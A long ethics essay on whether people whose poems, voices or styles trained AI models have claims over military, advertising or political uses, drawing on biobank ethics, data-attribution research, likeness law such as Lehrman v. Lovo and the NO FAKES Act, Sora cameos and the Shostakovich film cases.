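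Even if it does, the argument also requires that the developer used the poet *merely* as a means. One proposed test is whether the developer prevented her from choosing whether to contribute to its end. The encyclopedia describes young hikers, lost on a mountain, who secretly follow a man who knows the way down. They give him no choice about helping them, yet many people would see nothing wrong in it. One way to fix the test is to require that the person had a *right* to make that choice. But then the poet has to show that she had a right to decide what others could do with her poems, which is what she hoped the argument would establish.

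The complaint is much stronger when someone obtains a contribution by deceit, since Kant's own example is a false promise. If a company collects voice recordings "to help patients who have lost their speech" while planning to make propaganda with them, it uses the speakers merely as means on almost any account. *Biobank donation in search of public benefits* raises a related worry that donors to medical research may feel used as a means when someone later patents the results and nothing secures public access to them. These donors at least gave for a purpose that others could betray, whereas the poet's page had no stated purpose.

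### Is there a claim not to be involved?

People are often involved in things they think are wrong. A pacifist's taxes help buy bombers, and a pacifist baker's bread may feed the pilots. Governments have often excused pacifists from fighting but hardly ever from paying the army's share of their taxes. Most societies recognize only a claim not to be forced to commit the act oneself, which is much narrower than step 3.

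A broader claim would need to rest on a right. *The ethics of biobanking*, a paper on donors' control over their samples, points out that wanting control doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, just as wanting a new laptop as a thank-you gift wouldn't. But some rights do include control. If a woman owns a camera, others need her permission to use it, and she can set conditions, such as keeping it out of the rain. The paper holds that people have similar control over their bodies and private information. For example, a patient who gives blood for a diagnosis has not permitted the clinician to use it in a work of art.

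On this view, step 3 is much stronger for some contributors than for others. A patient whose therapy transcripts trained a model had a right to keep them private, and so to decide how they were used. The poet gave up her right to keep the poems private when she put them online. She may still have a right against copying, but that right falls under copyright law and would not depend on whether the copy later helped a ministry or a hospital.

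### The understanding on which people shared

Contributors can also make a claim without relying on complicity. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum argues that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, an idea she calls *contextual integrity*. These norms cover the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A patient tells her doctor about her drinking on the understanding that the information will stay within her care. If the doctor tells her employer, he breaks that understanding even if she never signed anything. A new flow of information that breaks the old norms is suspect, but its defenders can still justify it by showing that it serves the purposes of the setting better.

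People have complained about this kind of breach. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people report on social media, quotes a user who was "completely horrified" to learn of a platform's deal with an AI company. Another complained that services "keep quietly changing their terms" and switching on permissions by default. Complaints gathered this way cannot show how common the feeling is, but they show that some users thought they had an understanding with the platform and blame the platform for breaking it.

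Contextual integrity concerns where information goes, but the poet objects to what a model does. No information about her reaches the ministry. If collecting her poems broke an understanding, it did so just as much when the model is later used to teach children to read. Contextual integrity therefore better supports a claim to have her poems removed than a claim about military use.

The exception is an understanding that includes a purpose. If people record their voices "for medical research only", that purpose is one of the terms, and using the recordings for recruitment advertising violates it. Most web pages state no purpose, and the instructions a website gives crawlers in its robots.txt file have little legal force. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that a court dismissed one of a publisher's claims against OpenAI because robots.txt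 directives "are merely requests". The ruling concerned a law against bypassing technical locks, so it doesn't settle whether ignoring such a request is decent.

### Something owed for labor

Developers earn money from work they mostly did not pay for. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that people's data should count as the product of their labor rather than as something companies find. The creative workers Kyi and colleagues interviewed all wanted payment if their work trained a model, and the researchers mention "data dividends" as a way of sharing the gains. Pistilli and Trevelin describe an existing program of this sort in medicine, run by the health data company Datavant, in which patients can opt in to sharing their records and receive compensation when these contribute to research results.

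However, being owed wages does not entitle someone to direct the business. A steelworker can demand his wages if the mill has cheated him, but whether or not he has been paid fairly, he cannot forbid the mill's customers to build warships. Payment also would not answer the poet's moral objection, just as it would not have answered Katie's, and the poet might even find the money distasteful.

A better version treats contributors as something like partners. Members of a cooperative share its profits and also vote on what it does. If millions of people jointly produced the model's abilities, perhaps they should have a similar vote. This would support a claim to be heard, but it would not give any single member a veto. The argument also has to explain why these people are partners and not suppliers, since selling milk to a cooperative cheese-maker does not make a farm a member.

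### Respect for a donor's values

*Safeguards needed for tissue donors* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports the argument that best fits moral objections. It comes from the philosopher Tom Tomlinson, one of the researchers behind the biobank surveys. Tomlinson argued that people donate in the hope of doing good, so they keep a moral stake in what happens to their tissue even after it is made anonymous. Ethicists had usually assumed that nobody owes donors anything further at that point. In his view, donors take "moral risks" as well as medical ones, and they need enough information to decide whether those risks are worth taking.

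This explains why a use that leaves a donor unharmed can still wrong her. If a researcher deliberately hides the use from her because she might refuse, he takes advantage of her generosity while disregarding the values that led her to give. De Vries and colleagues add that consent is doubtful when the person asking for it withholds something that would matter to the decision. They also reject the idea that a biobank can ignore concerns held only by a minority, partly because minority groups may have good reasons to be wary of research.

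The argument also avoids the difficulty with step 1. A biobank can respect a donor who opposes abortion research without agreeing with her, just as a host can respect a guest's religious diet.

But respect for a person's values has limits when other people's interests are at stake. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* discusses the possibility that brain tissue grown from donated cells might become conscious and suffer. A donor's consent can justify risks to herself but not risks to the organoid, which fall outside the proper scope of her autonomy. The same reasoning seems to apply to refusals. The poet's values have authority over her own life and work, but not over whether a city gets help with its air defenses.

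Tomlinson's proposals stay within that limit. He wanted biobanks to send donors plain-language summaries of research projects, tell them when their tissue might go to controversial work, and let them withdraw their samples at any time. He did not propose letting one donor's objection stop a study. His argument also starts from a donor who was asked to give for a purpose. It fits UK Biobank's volunteers well and people who rate a chatbot's answers fairly well. Extending it to the poet requires assuming that a developer who never asked her owes her at least as much respect as one who did. That assumption is plausible, but it mainly supports asking for her permission.

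### What publishing gives away

All these grounds conflict with an old view of publication, which holds that anyone who publishes accepts that strangers will learn from the work and use what they learn as they judge right. The author of a chemistry textbook cannot require her readers to stay out of weapons laboratories. Military officers have long read pacifist poetry, and some presumably write better because of it. If authors could attach moral conditions to what readers learned, reading any work would risk binding the reader to its author's conditions, and the poet herself would owe restraint to every writer who had influenced her.

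Some authors defend this freedom for machines as well as people. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit, filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, arguing that authors build on existing works and that the law must keep protecting learning and creative reuse. Kang counts 56 briefs from outsiders to the case, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither side. The Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue from a flood of AI-generated books, and entertainment unions also sided with the plaintiffs. The dispute is about copyright and markets, not moral objections, but it shows that authors and their organizations disagree about what publication permits.

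The poet might reply that she accepted human readers, who have a conscience, learn slowly and can refuse an order. A company's model is a product that thousands of officers can use at once, and its owner decides what it will refuse. This difference gives the company more responsibility than a teacher has for a former pupil, but it does not obviously give the poet more authority. A military academy that teaches from a published book also uses the author's work for its own purposes on a large scale, and the author has no claim to stop the course.

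Authors have always published without knowing what readers would do with their work, so the fact that nobody publishing in 2005 could have foreseen language models adds little to an objector's claim. Foresight matters more when someone has agreed to a specific use, as a voice actor does in a contract.

The view about publication is therefore a good reply to the poet's objection to the model learning from her work. It doesn't cover patients, people who chat with an assistant, or users whose email provider trains a model on their messages, because they never published their words or offered them to strangers. It also doesn't settle what happens when a model reproduces something recognizable as one person's, since learning to write from a novelist doesn't give a reader permission to sign her name.

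### Nine parts in a billion

Even if one of these grounds succeeds, each person's part in the model is minute. Suppose a novelist's book comes to 130,000 tokens and the corpus has 15 trillion:

130,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000087

Her share of the training text is about nine parts in a billion. If credit for the model's output were divided in the same proportion, a ministry would have to generate about 115,000 briefings of 1,000 tokens each before she was credited with one token.

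A source's share of the corpus is only a rough guide to its influence. Developers repeat some sources during training and skip others, and a model may learn things from a book on a rare subject that it learns nowhere else. But thousands of other novels supply most of what a model learns about English from any one novel. If the developer left this one out, the ministry would almost certainly notice no difference. On this view, it is hard to see how the novelist is involved in the briefings at all.

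The classic reply comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim wired to a machine. Each torturer presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand machines by an amount too small for anyone to feel. Together they leave the victims in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if its own effect is imperceptible. Kutz uses a real case, the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that a single crew could say it made no difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that Kutz rejects two assumptions most of us grow up with: that we are responsible only for harms we made a difference to, and only for harms we could control.

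These cases refute the idea that a contribution doesn't matter morally because it is tiny, but they give the novelist only limited help. Parfit's torturers know what they are doing, and he makes that knowledge a condition of their acting wrongly, whereas the novelist did not know. More importantly, Parfit explains how a small contributor can be guilty, and a torturer's guilt gives him no claim against the other torturers or whoever built the machines. Parfit's reasoning therefore shows that the novelist's part in the briefings could matter morally, but not that the developer owes her anything because of it.

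Elections suggest a better answer to the objection from size. Someone who votes with 115 million others has about the same share in the result as the novelist has in the model, yet nobody thinks she has no claim to vote. Her claim rests on her standing as a citizen who must live under the result, not on the size of her influence. If contributors have some comparable standing, a share of nine parts in a billion doesn't cancel their claim to be heard. It does count heavily against a veto, just as no citizen can block a government by voting against it.

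### Can anyone trace a contribution?

Researchers have tried to replace the crude share of tokens with a measure of actual influence. One tool is the *influence function*, which estimates what would happen to an answer if a given text had counted slightly more in training:

influence of a text on an answer ≈ how extra weight on the text would shift the model's parameters × how that shift would change the answer

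Another approach, *Data Shapley values*, adapts a method for dividing a team's winnings. A text's value is how much adding it improves the model on some test, averaged over every order in which the training texts could be added one at a time. For a hundred texts, the number of possible orders has 158 digits, so nobody computes this directly for a large model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid the problem by calculating values for each small update during training and adding them up. Their most efficient version adds very little computation to training.

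These measures can disagree about whether someone made a difference. Suppose two texts contain the same fact, and the test is whether the model knows it. Removing either text alone changes nothing, so by that measure neither contributed. A Shapley value instead averages what a text adds over every order in which the texts could be added. Whichever text comes first supplies the fact, and each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of one half. If a million texts contain the fact, each gets a millionth. The removal measure suggests that the novelist has no grounds for complaint, while Shapley values give her a very small share, and we can't determine by experiment which measure should count morally.

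A text can also resemble a model's answer without having influenced it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages that most affected an eight-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions. The most influential passages often did not state the fact, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. Someone who finds her own sentence in the training data has therefore not shown that it produced the answer, and a text that did affect the answer may look irrelevant.

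Chance also makes a text's influence hard to trace. Two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the batches vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how a text changes the whole range of models that training might produce. One novel among trillions of tokens would probably make far less difference than the ordinary variation between runs. Ghosal and colleagues gave each source separate neurons, which makes some contributions traceable, but not what a model learns from many sources in common.

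Tracing can thus identify sources that are unusually important to an ability, such as the only manual on a particular radar. It could also help to divide payments. It is much less useful for moral objections. A text's Data Shapley value can be negative, which means the text made the model worse at the test. If the poet learned that her poems had made the ministry's briefings slightly worse, she would probably still object to their use, because her complaint does not depend on how much they helped.

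### Does the claim belong to a group?

Contributors may matter as a group even if each one's contribution is too small to matter alone. Parfit argues that when people harm others together, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the ministry's briefings, that group is enormous. If 10,000 novelists withdrew books of 130,000 tokens each, the corpus would shrink by less than a hundredth of one percent, and the briefings would go on. Everyone who writes English online could perhaps prevent them, but that group includes soldiers, defense contractors and many people who approve of the briefings.

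Contributors also don't form the kind of group Kutz had in mind. His groups act together because their members' intentions overlap, and people connected only by a crawler having collected their data share no project. A group with no way to form a common view can hardly have an objection.

Some smaller groups are better placed to make such a claim. Suppose that nearly all the recordings in a minority language come from one community, and an army uses a model trained on them to interrogate prisoners who speak it. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the community's contribution is *central*, because the wrong could not easily have happened without it. The community may also have elders, a council or some other way of deciding what it thinks. The Havasupai, whose blood researchers used to study schizophrenia, were such a group, with a shared history and complaint.

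But these features support different conclusions. Being indispensable gives a group bargaining power, which matters if its members can withhold their data together, but it doesn't make their objection right. A council's decision may also not reflect the views of every member who was recorded. Still, the developer has a moral reason to consult the group as a group, because it can't easily replace the group's contribution and can ask somebody who speaks for the group.

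### From a claim to a refusal

Even if all these doubts are answered and the poet has a claim against the developer, it is still unclear what the model should do when a staff officer asks for a briefing.

If a man borrows a friend's camera on condition that he keeps it out of the rain, and then uses it in a storm, he wrongs her. She can demand the camera back, an apology and the cost of repairs, but she does not gain the right to decide which of his photographs he may show and to whom. *The ethics of biobanking* makes a similar distinction for donors, who can limit what they permit others to do with their samples but cannot give the biobank orders, because it does not work for them.

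The developer likewise has several ways to make amends. It could leave the poems out of its next model, pay her, tell her what the model is for, or ask before it collects anything else. Each addresses one of the grounds for her claim, and none would stop the ministry from getting its briefings. To justify a refusal, she would have to show that refusing is what the developer owes *her*, and that it is fair to make the officer, and whoever depends on his briefing, worse off to meet an obligation they did not incur.

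It is hardest to show that a contributor's objection gives her a claim on others when the model draws only on general abilities that millions of people supplied. It is easier when the output contains something that belongs to her, such as the sound of her voice, because the model can then refuse to produce that and still help with the rest.

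## Does imitating a person's voice or style need that person's agreement?

A hypothetical radio presenter called Nora has talked about gardening for thirty years and thinks gambling ruins lives. A betting company wants some of her appeal for its advertisements, and its AI model could copy four things.

The model could copy her *likeness*, the features by which people recognize her, such as her voice or face. It could copy her *style*, for example by writing a script with her long digressions and late punchlines for someone else to read. It could copy her *persona*, the gruff veteran she plays on air who scolds listeners for overwatering. Or it could repeat her *ideas*, such as her theory of when to prune roses.

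The case for needing Nora's agreement gets weaker as we move from her voice to her style, her persona and her ideas. People who hear her voice recommend a bookmaker will probably think she recommends it. A script in her style may remind devoted listeners of her, but they won't assume she wrote it. Her persona points to her even less, since plenty of performers could play a gruff gardener, and she may have modeled hers on an uncle. Once she has explained her theory of pruning, anyone can use it without thinking of her. Giving her control also becomes a greater burden on other people. The company can choose from thousands of other voices, but if gardeners needed her permission to use what she taught them, they would be worse off than if they had never listened to her.

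The boundary between style and identity is blurry. A singer's phrasing is part of her style and also part of how people recognize her, and a persona with a famous catchphrase can identify its owner as surely as a face. Such cases depend on whether the audience would take the imitation for the real person.

### The sound-alike test

The betting company could make an advertisement in Nora's voice by training a model on her broadcasts, or by training it only on recordings of an impressionist imitating her. The two advertisements would sound the same, and listeners would draw the same conclusion about Nora. She would have the same complaint about both, although she contributed only to the first.

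In a third version, the company trains a speech model on Nora and ten thousand other broadcasters, and makes the advertisement in a voice that nobody would mistake for hers. She is a contributor again, but no listener connects her with betting. She is in much the same position as the pacifist poet, and would find it just as hard to show that the company owes her anything.

Her claim over the advertisement therefore rests on her identity, and her contribution adds little to that claim. Something like the second version happened to the singer Bette Midler in the 1980s. Ford's advertising agency tried to hire her for a car commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had licensed the song and didn't use any of Midler's recordings. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Midler could sue, because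 the sellers had taken something that was not theirs.

The same reasoning helps people who cannot find out whether a developer used their data. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Sora Is Generating Videos of Real People*, describes a clip from OpenAI's video generator that closely resembled the streamer Pokimane. OpenAI had long refused to say whether it trained Sora on YouTube videos, and Al-Sibai took the resemblance as a sign that it had. But a streamer who objects to such clips has the same reason to want them stopped whether or not OpenAI trained Sora on those videos.

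Cases where two people naturally sound alike are harder to judge. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice ChatGPT, objected that one of its voices, Sky, sounded eerily like her. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said that another actress had recorded it in her own natural voice. If so, that actress had an interest too, since she hardly needs Johansson's permission to use her own voice. A star's claim is strong when a company sets out to make people think of her, but much weaker when the resemblance is accidental.

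### What the law protects

American law on the likenesses of living people mostly fits the sound-alike test. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people a right in their own voice, and a simulation counts as the person's voice if listeners can tell who it is. In New York, a company needs written consent to use a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade.

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, used that law to sue Lovo, an AI company that sells text-to-speech software. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken took their account of the facts as true because he was deciding which of their claims could go ahead. According to the actors, Lovo's staff approached them anonymously on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. In 2023 the actors heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice on a podcast. Lovo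 had been selling clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

Copyright did not help the actors against the clones. It covers a particular recording, and American law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however closely. But Oetken allowed the claim under New York's likeness law, which the state's courts read as protecting a person's identity. A cartoon can break that law if people recognize the person in it. That reasoning seems to cover Nora's impressionist too, though that question didn't come up in the case.

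The ruling also bears on persona and style. New York courts have consistently dismissed claims from people who recognized some of their traits in a fictional character with a different name. Oetken distinguished those cases because Lovo had allegedly copied the actors' voices "whole cloth" instead of borrowing a quality such as tone or pitch.

No court has decided whether Lovo did what the actors say. The company said it had permission, and it later went bankrupt. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken halted the case in May 2026 and that Lovo estimated its assets at about $245,000. Even a good claim may bring in little money if the defendant is a small startup.

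Congress has considered a national version of the right. The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would let people decide who may use a *digital replica* of them. The bill as introduced defined this as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. That definition doesn't depend on what data trained the model. The bill would also cover the dead for a limited time. It would excuse a purely coincidental resemblance, but only to someone who isn't publicly known or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. That limit seems unfair to an unknown actress whose voice happens to resemble a star's.

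The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), although several senators worried about free speech. On September 30, one of its sponsors, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it, so it did not pass. If the bill does pass later, older state laws such as Tennessee's will remain in force.

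The bill would govern models less than its name suggests. It targets people who publish unauthorized replicas, platforms that keep hosting them after a complaint, and products whose main purpose is to copy specific people without permission. A company that offers a general-purpose model would not be liable merely because a customer used it to clone Nora. The developer would still decide whether the model should refuse that customer.

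### Agreeing to some uses and not others

Nora might be happy to let a charity use her voice to read gardening books to blind people. A right over her likeness is useful partly because it lets her allow that use and refuse the bookmaker without having to persuade anyone that gambling is wrong. She could lose that choice by signing one agreement that permitted every future use, like the blanket consent that many biobank donors dislike.

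Lawmakers have tried to prevent that. California's AB 2602, passed in 2024, covers contract terms that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The US Senate bill would require a similar description in every license and limit licenses from living adults to ten years. Pistilli and Trevelin's imaginary voice actor, who agreed to audiobooks and then heard his voice endorse a politician, would have a good case under a rule like this. The rule would help him less if his contract said "advertising and promotion". A court might find that specific enough, even though he couldn't tell from it which products or candidates he would be promoting.

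The federal bill would exempt licenses under a union agreement that deals with digital replicas. Unions can win terms that one actor could not. For example, the 2025 agreement that ended a strike by American video game performers requires companies to get consent for replicas and lets performers suspend that consent for new material during a later strike. A performer who objects to strikebreaking can therefore stop a company from using her replica for it. But a union bargains for its members together and may overlook an objection that few of them share.

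Freelancers have to protect their own interests. Fiverr's terms for voice work had three tiers. The basic purchase covered any purpose except commercials. Buyers paid more to promote a product, and more again to use a recording in radio, television or internet advertisements. These terms sorted uses mostly by their value to the buyer, so a client who bought the top tier could advertise a bookmaker or a hospice.

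Lehrman and Sage had asked for more protection than that. Lehrman's client assured him that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and would not be used for anything else. Sage was told that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would only be used internally. Oetken held that these assurances, sent as chat messages, could plausibly amount to binding contracts, so the contract claims could proceed too.

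Contribution matters for a voice when someone hands over recordings on stated conditions. If the buyer breaks those conditions, she has a claim even if nobody recognizes her in the result. The claim is only against the buyer, so Lehrman had no such claim against the podcast's producers, who had promised him nothing. But his right over his likeness can bind companies he has never dealt with.

### A setting for personal objections

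For about six months, OpenAI ran a system in which people's objections directly shaped what a model would produce. The Sora app, launched on September 30, 2025, let users record a *cameo*, a version of their face and voice that others could put into AI-generated videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that users chose who could use their cameo, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete every video that included it, even other people's drafts.

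At first, people had almost no say over what their Sora cameos did. According to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*, users made videos in which other people's cameos expressed political views opposite to those people's own. Sora added a watermark to show that the videos were artificial, but some users soon found ways to remove it. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was surprised that people didn't want their cameos to say things they found "deeply problematic".

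In October OpenAI let Sora users write restrictions in ordinary language on videos that featured them. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, gave the examples "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word". The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* presents the change as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes. Users didn't have to give a reason, and their restrictions applied when somebody else asked for a video of them. This veto was narrow, because the other person could still make the political video with an invented face. It also didn't depend on whose footage had trained Sora, so it protected people as recognizable individuals and not as contributors of training data.

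Written restrictions work only for uses that a person can foresee and describe. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she looked pregnant. She realized it was fetish content because his profile contained only videos of women with big, pregnant bellies. Few people would have thought to prohibit such a video in their settings. Willison (2025), a programmer who discussed her account on his blog, found it hard to imagine software that could recognize every fetish. A filter might have allowed this video, because it was objectionable for its maker's purpose, which showed only in his other videos.

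OpenAI later added a broader, optional setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept her out of embarrassing situations (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). This might well have stopped the pregnancy video, but it would also have stopped many harmless jokes, and she would have had to turn it on. A larger gap, according to the same document, was that users could also upload photographs of other people and animate them after declaring that those people had agreed. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly, but the person in the photograph had no way to set limits and might never learn that the video existed.

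OpenAI published that document on March 23, 2026, and announced the next day that it was closing Sora. AP (2026) notes that the app had raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere, but the company cited money and computing power as its reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power while OpenAI was trying to narrow its focus. The app and website closed on April 26, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model. The restrictions users had set ended with the product. They had never applied to other companies' video generators and could not affect clips people had already saved.

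### Parody, impressions and criticism

If every imitation needed its subject's agreement, politicians could stop impressionists from mocking them. Impressionists generally don't ask permission, and their subjects would often refuse it. Critics may also have to portray people without their agreement, as when a documentary about a fraudster shows him.

A comedian who has Nora's voice rant about slugs is commenting on Nora, and the joke depends on the audience knowing who she is. The bookmaker uses her voice only because listeners trust it, and for a purpose she rejects. Her agreement matters much more for the bookmaker's use. However, some advertisements are also jokes about celebrities, and courts will have to decide what those are mainly for.

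The US Senate bill makes exceptions for news, documentaries, satire, parody and criticism, unless the material is sexually explicit. Its critics doubt that the exceptions would work. Cruz asked whether satire from sites like The Onion might break the law. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, and NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid that risk. A satirist could appeal, but only with a notarized signature, and a platform that chose to restore the video would have to wait at least 14 days, by which time an election might be over.

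Developers face the same problem when they decide what a model will refuse. Sora blocked public figures unless they had made a cameo themselves, which protected them from fake endorsements but also gave politicians a veto over satire. A human impressionist is easier to tolerate than a clone because the audience can usually see that she isn't the person she is imitating. With a good clone, the only clue may be a caption, and people can share the clip without it. A sensible rule for a model might therefore allow obvious caricature of public figures without permission, but require agreement for realistic speech in a real person's voice. Satirists would lose a few jokes that depend on being believed for a moment, but they could still mock anyone.

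### Style that points to nobody

Suppose the bookmaker gives up on using Nora's voice. Instead, it uses a model trained on her scripts to write betting advertisements with her digressions and late jokes, and an unknown actor reads them. Nobody who hears the advertisements thinks of Nora. Any claim she has now must come from her contribution to the training data, since her identity no longer plays any part.

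Nora's contribution is easier to single out than the poet's. The model would write good English without her scripts, but it might not be able to write like her. Ghosal and colleagues were able to switch off most of what their model had learned only from one source. They did not test style, but if a rare style behaves the same way, a developer who used their design could remove much of her manner without damaging the rest of the model. That makes removal more practical for her than for the poet, but it doesn't show that the developer owes it to her.

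The main argument against a claim over style is that people have always learned by imitation. Benjamin Franklin taught himself to write with essays from *The Spectator*, a London periodical. He made brief notes on each sentence, put them aside for a few days, rebuilt the essay in his own words and compared it with the original. He later used what he had learned in political arguments that the essayists did not live to judge. Nora presumably learned from other broadcasters in a similar way.

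The law places almost no limits on imitating a style. Copyright protects the words of Nora's scripts but not her style. Some countries also give authors a right of integrity, which lets them object to treatment of a work that damages their honor, but this right doesn't cover style either.

Someone might reply that Franklin needed months of practice and produced one man's essays, whereas a model can write ten thousand scripts in Nora's manner in a morning. Much of the harm would be to her income. Another harm is closer to her objection. If betting advertisements in her manner flooded the radio, listeners might start to associate that manner with betting, and she would sound like an advertisement whenever she spoke. But that would harm her identity, and a thousand copywriters who had never fed her scripts to a model could do the same.

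Many requests for a style mention the person by name, even if the result doesn't. A developer could have its model refuse to write "like Nora" while still letting it write digressive prose about gardens. Sora had a similar rule for sound. It blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists, which goes further than American copyright law does. Users can easily get around such rules by describing the style without the name. The rules also get in the way of students, critics and parodists, who have good reasons to name the writer they are imitating. Nora's objection doesn't justify a veto over a way of writing, but it is a reason for the model to be more careful when someone plans to pass the result off as hers. It could also count as one consideration when a user asks for her style to sell something she opposes.

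Some contributors want to be anonymous. The French designer whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed, for instance, wanted no credit. If nobody recognized his style in a far-right group's posters, his public identity would be safe, but he would still be angry that his work helped make them. The sound-alike test gives him no claim on that basis.

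## May contributors refuse to have their words serve political persuasion?

In May 1948, 20th Century-Fox released *The Iron Curtain*, a film about a Soviet embassy clerk who exposes a spy ring in Canada. Almost all of its music came from Dmitri Shostakovich, Sergei Prokofiev, Aram Khachaturian and Nikolai Myaskovsky, four Soviet composers who had not agreed to help make an anti-Soviet film. Lawyers sued in their names in New York and lost, but a French company that held their rights sued in Paris and won. These cases are the closest precedent for a writer who discovers that a model trained on her work is drafting leaflets for a party she opposes.

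### Two courts and one film

Anyone could use the music in the United States, where it was in the public domain because the country had no copyright agreement with the Soviet Union. The composers' lawyers therefore argued on other grounds. They said that the film's use of the music implied the composers' approval, which made them look disloyal to their country. They also invoked the composers' *moral right*, an author's personal right over a work, separate from the right to earn money from it.

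In *Shostakovich v. Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp* (1948), Judge Edward Koch rejected these arguments. He reasoned that using public-domain music does not imply the composer's approval, because anyone may use it without asking. But audiences probably don't think this way, since few people in a cinema know which music is in the public domain. The credits named all four men, and their music played for about 45 of the film's 87 minutes. On the moral right, Koch noted that nobody had accused the studio of distorting the music. He accepted that a court might conceivably protect an author in such a case, but asked whether the standard would be good taste, artistic worth, political beliefs or moral concepts.

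Police in Paris seized the film in July 1949. A lower court lifted the seizure, but in January 1953 an appeals court upheld it and awarded the French company two million francs. The judgment, which WIPO (1954) reproduces in French, rests on ordinary copyright, not on the moral right of integrity. A law of 1793 gave authors a monopoly over the use of their works, and the court held that foreigners enjoy every private right in France that no law expressly denies them. The studio had used the music without consent, so the seizure was lawful. The judges mentioned moral harm only when they set the damages.

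The two courts therefore disagreed about whether the music had copyright protection, and neither held that using it for a hostile cause was wrong in itself. Even a composer who loved the film could have won in Paris if the studio had used the music without permission.

It is also unclear whether the composers objected. Platte (2022), in *Mixed Motives*, describes a letter of protest in a Soviet newspaper that the four had "allegedly signed", and cites a historian who found almost no evidence that they knew about the New York lawsuit. Two months before the letter appeared, the Soviet authorities had condemned all four for bourgeois tendencies, so the composers were hardly free to refuse to sign. A developer who receives a protest on behalf of thousands of writers should find out whether the writers agree with it.

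### What the right of integrity protects

The Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, has included a right of integrity since 1928. The original wording let authors object to any "distortion, mutilation, or other modification" of a work that would harm their honor or reputation (Strauss 1959, *The Moral Right of the Author*, a study for the US Copyright Office). A 1948 revision added "any other action" that would do so. On a broad reading, the added words would cover a faithful performance in a disgraceful setting, which is roughly what the composers' side complained of.

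However, Strauss found that European courts rarely went that far. They mostly protected an author's credit and prevented damaging changes, and judges decided for themselves whether a change was damaging. In 1958, Charlie Chaplin won a case in Paris against a version of his silent film *The Kid* with music and subtitles he had not approved. In 1928, Germany's highest court ruled that a publisher could not insert criticism of a contributor's article into its text.

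American courts have sometimes reached similar results on other legal grounds. In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Co* (1976), an appeals court said US copyright law did not recognize moral rights, but still sided with the comedy group Monty Python against a broadcaster that had heavily cut its programs. A 1990 case involved political persuasion more directly. A conservative group campaigning against public arts funding mailed cropped sexual images from David Wojnarowicz's collages to members of Congress, newspapers, and Christian leaders and radio stations. Wojnarowicz won under a New York law that protects artists' reputations. The group could still attack him and his funding, but it could not present the fragments as his work.

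Strauss thought Koch had asked the right question. He thought letting a composer suppress music in a film because he disliked the film's politics "would come close to censorship". That worry is less serious when the objector controls one replaceable work, because the film can go ahead with different music.

### Songs at rallies

Musicians can often get a song withdrawn from a political campaign. In the United States, a campaign that plays songs at rallies usually needs a license from an organization that collects fees for songwriters. One of these, BMI, lets songwriters exclude their work from its license for campaigns. In 2020 it told Donald Trump's campaign that the Rolling Stones had done so. A songwriter who does this does not have to show that the candidate is wrong or that anyone would mistake the song for an endorsement. Sora similarly let users bar political commentary from videos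 of themselves.

A veto over a campaign's use of a song burdens other people very little, since the candidate can play a different song and say the same things. But the veto belongs to whoever controls the rights to the song, so it protects musicians' convictions only when they control those rights. A company may have bought them, and a singer who performs other people's songs may have no say under the license, even if the crowd thinks of the song as hers.

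### A leaflet with nobody's words in it

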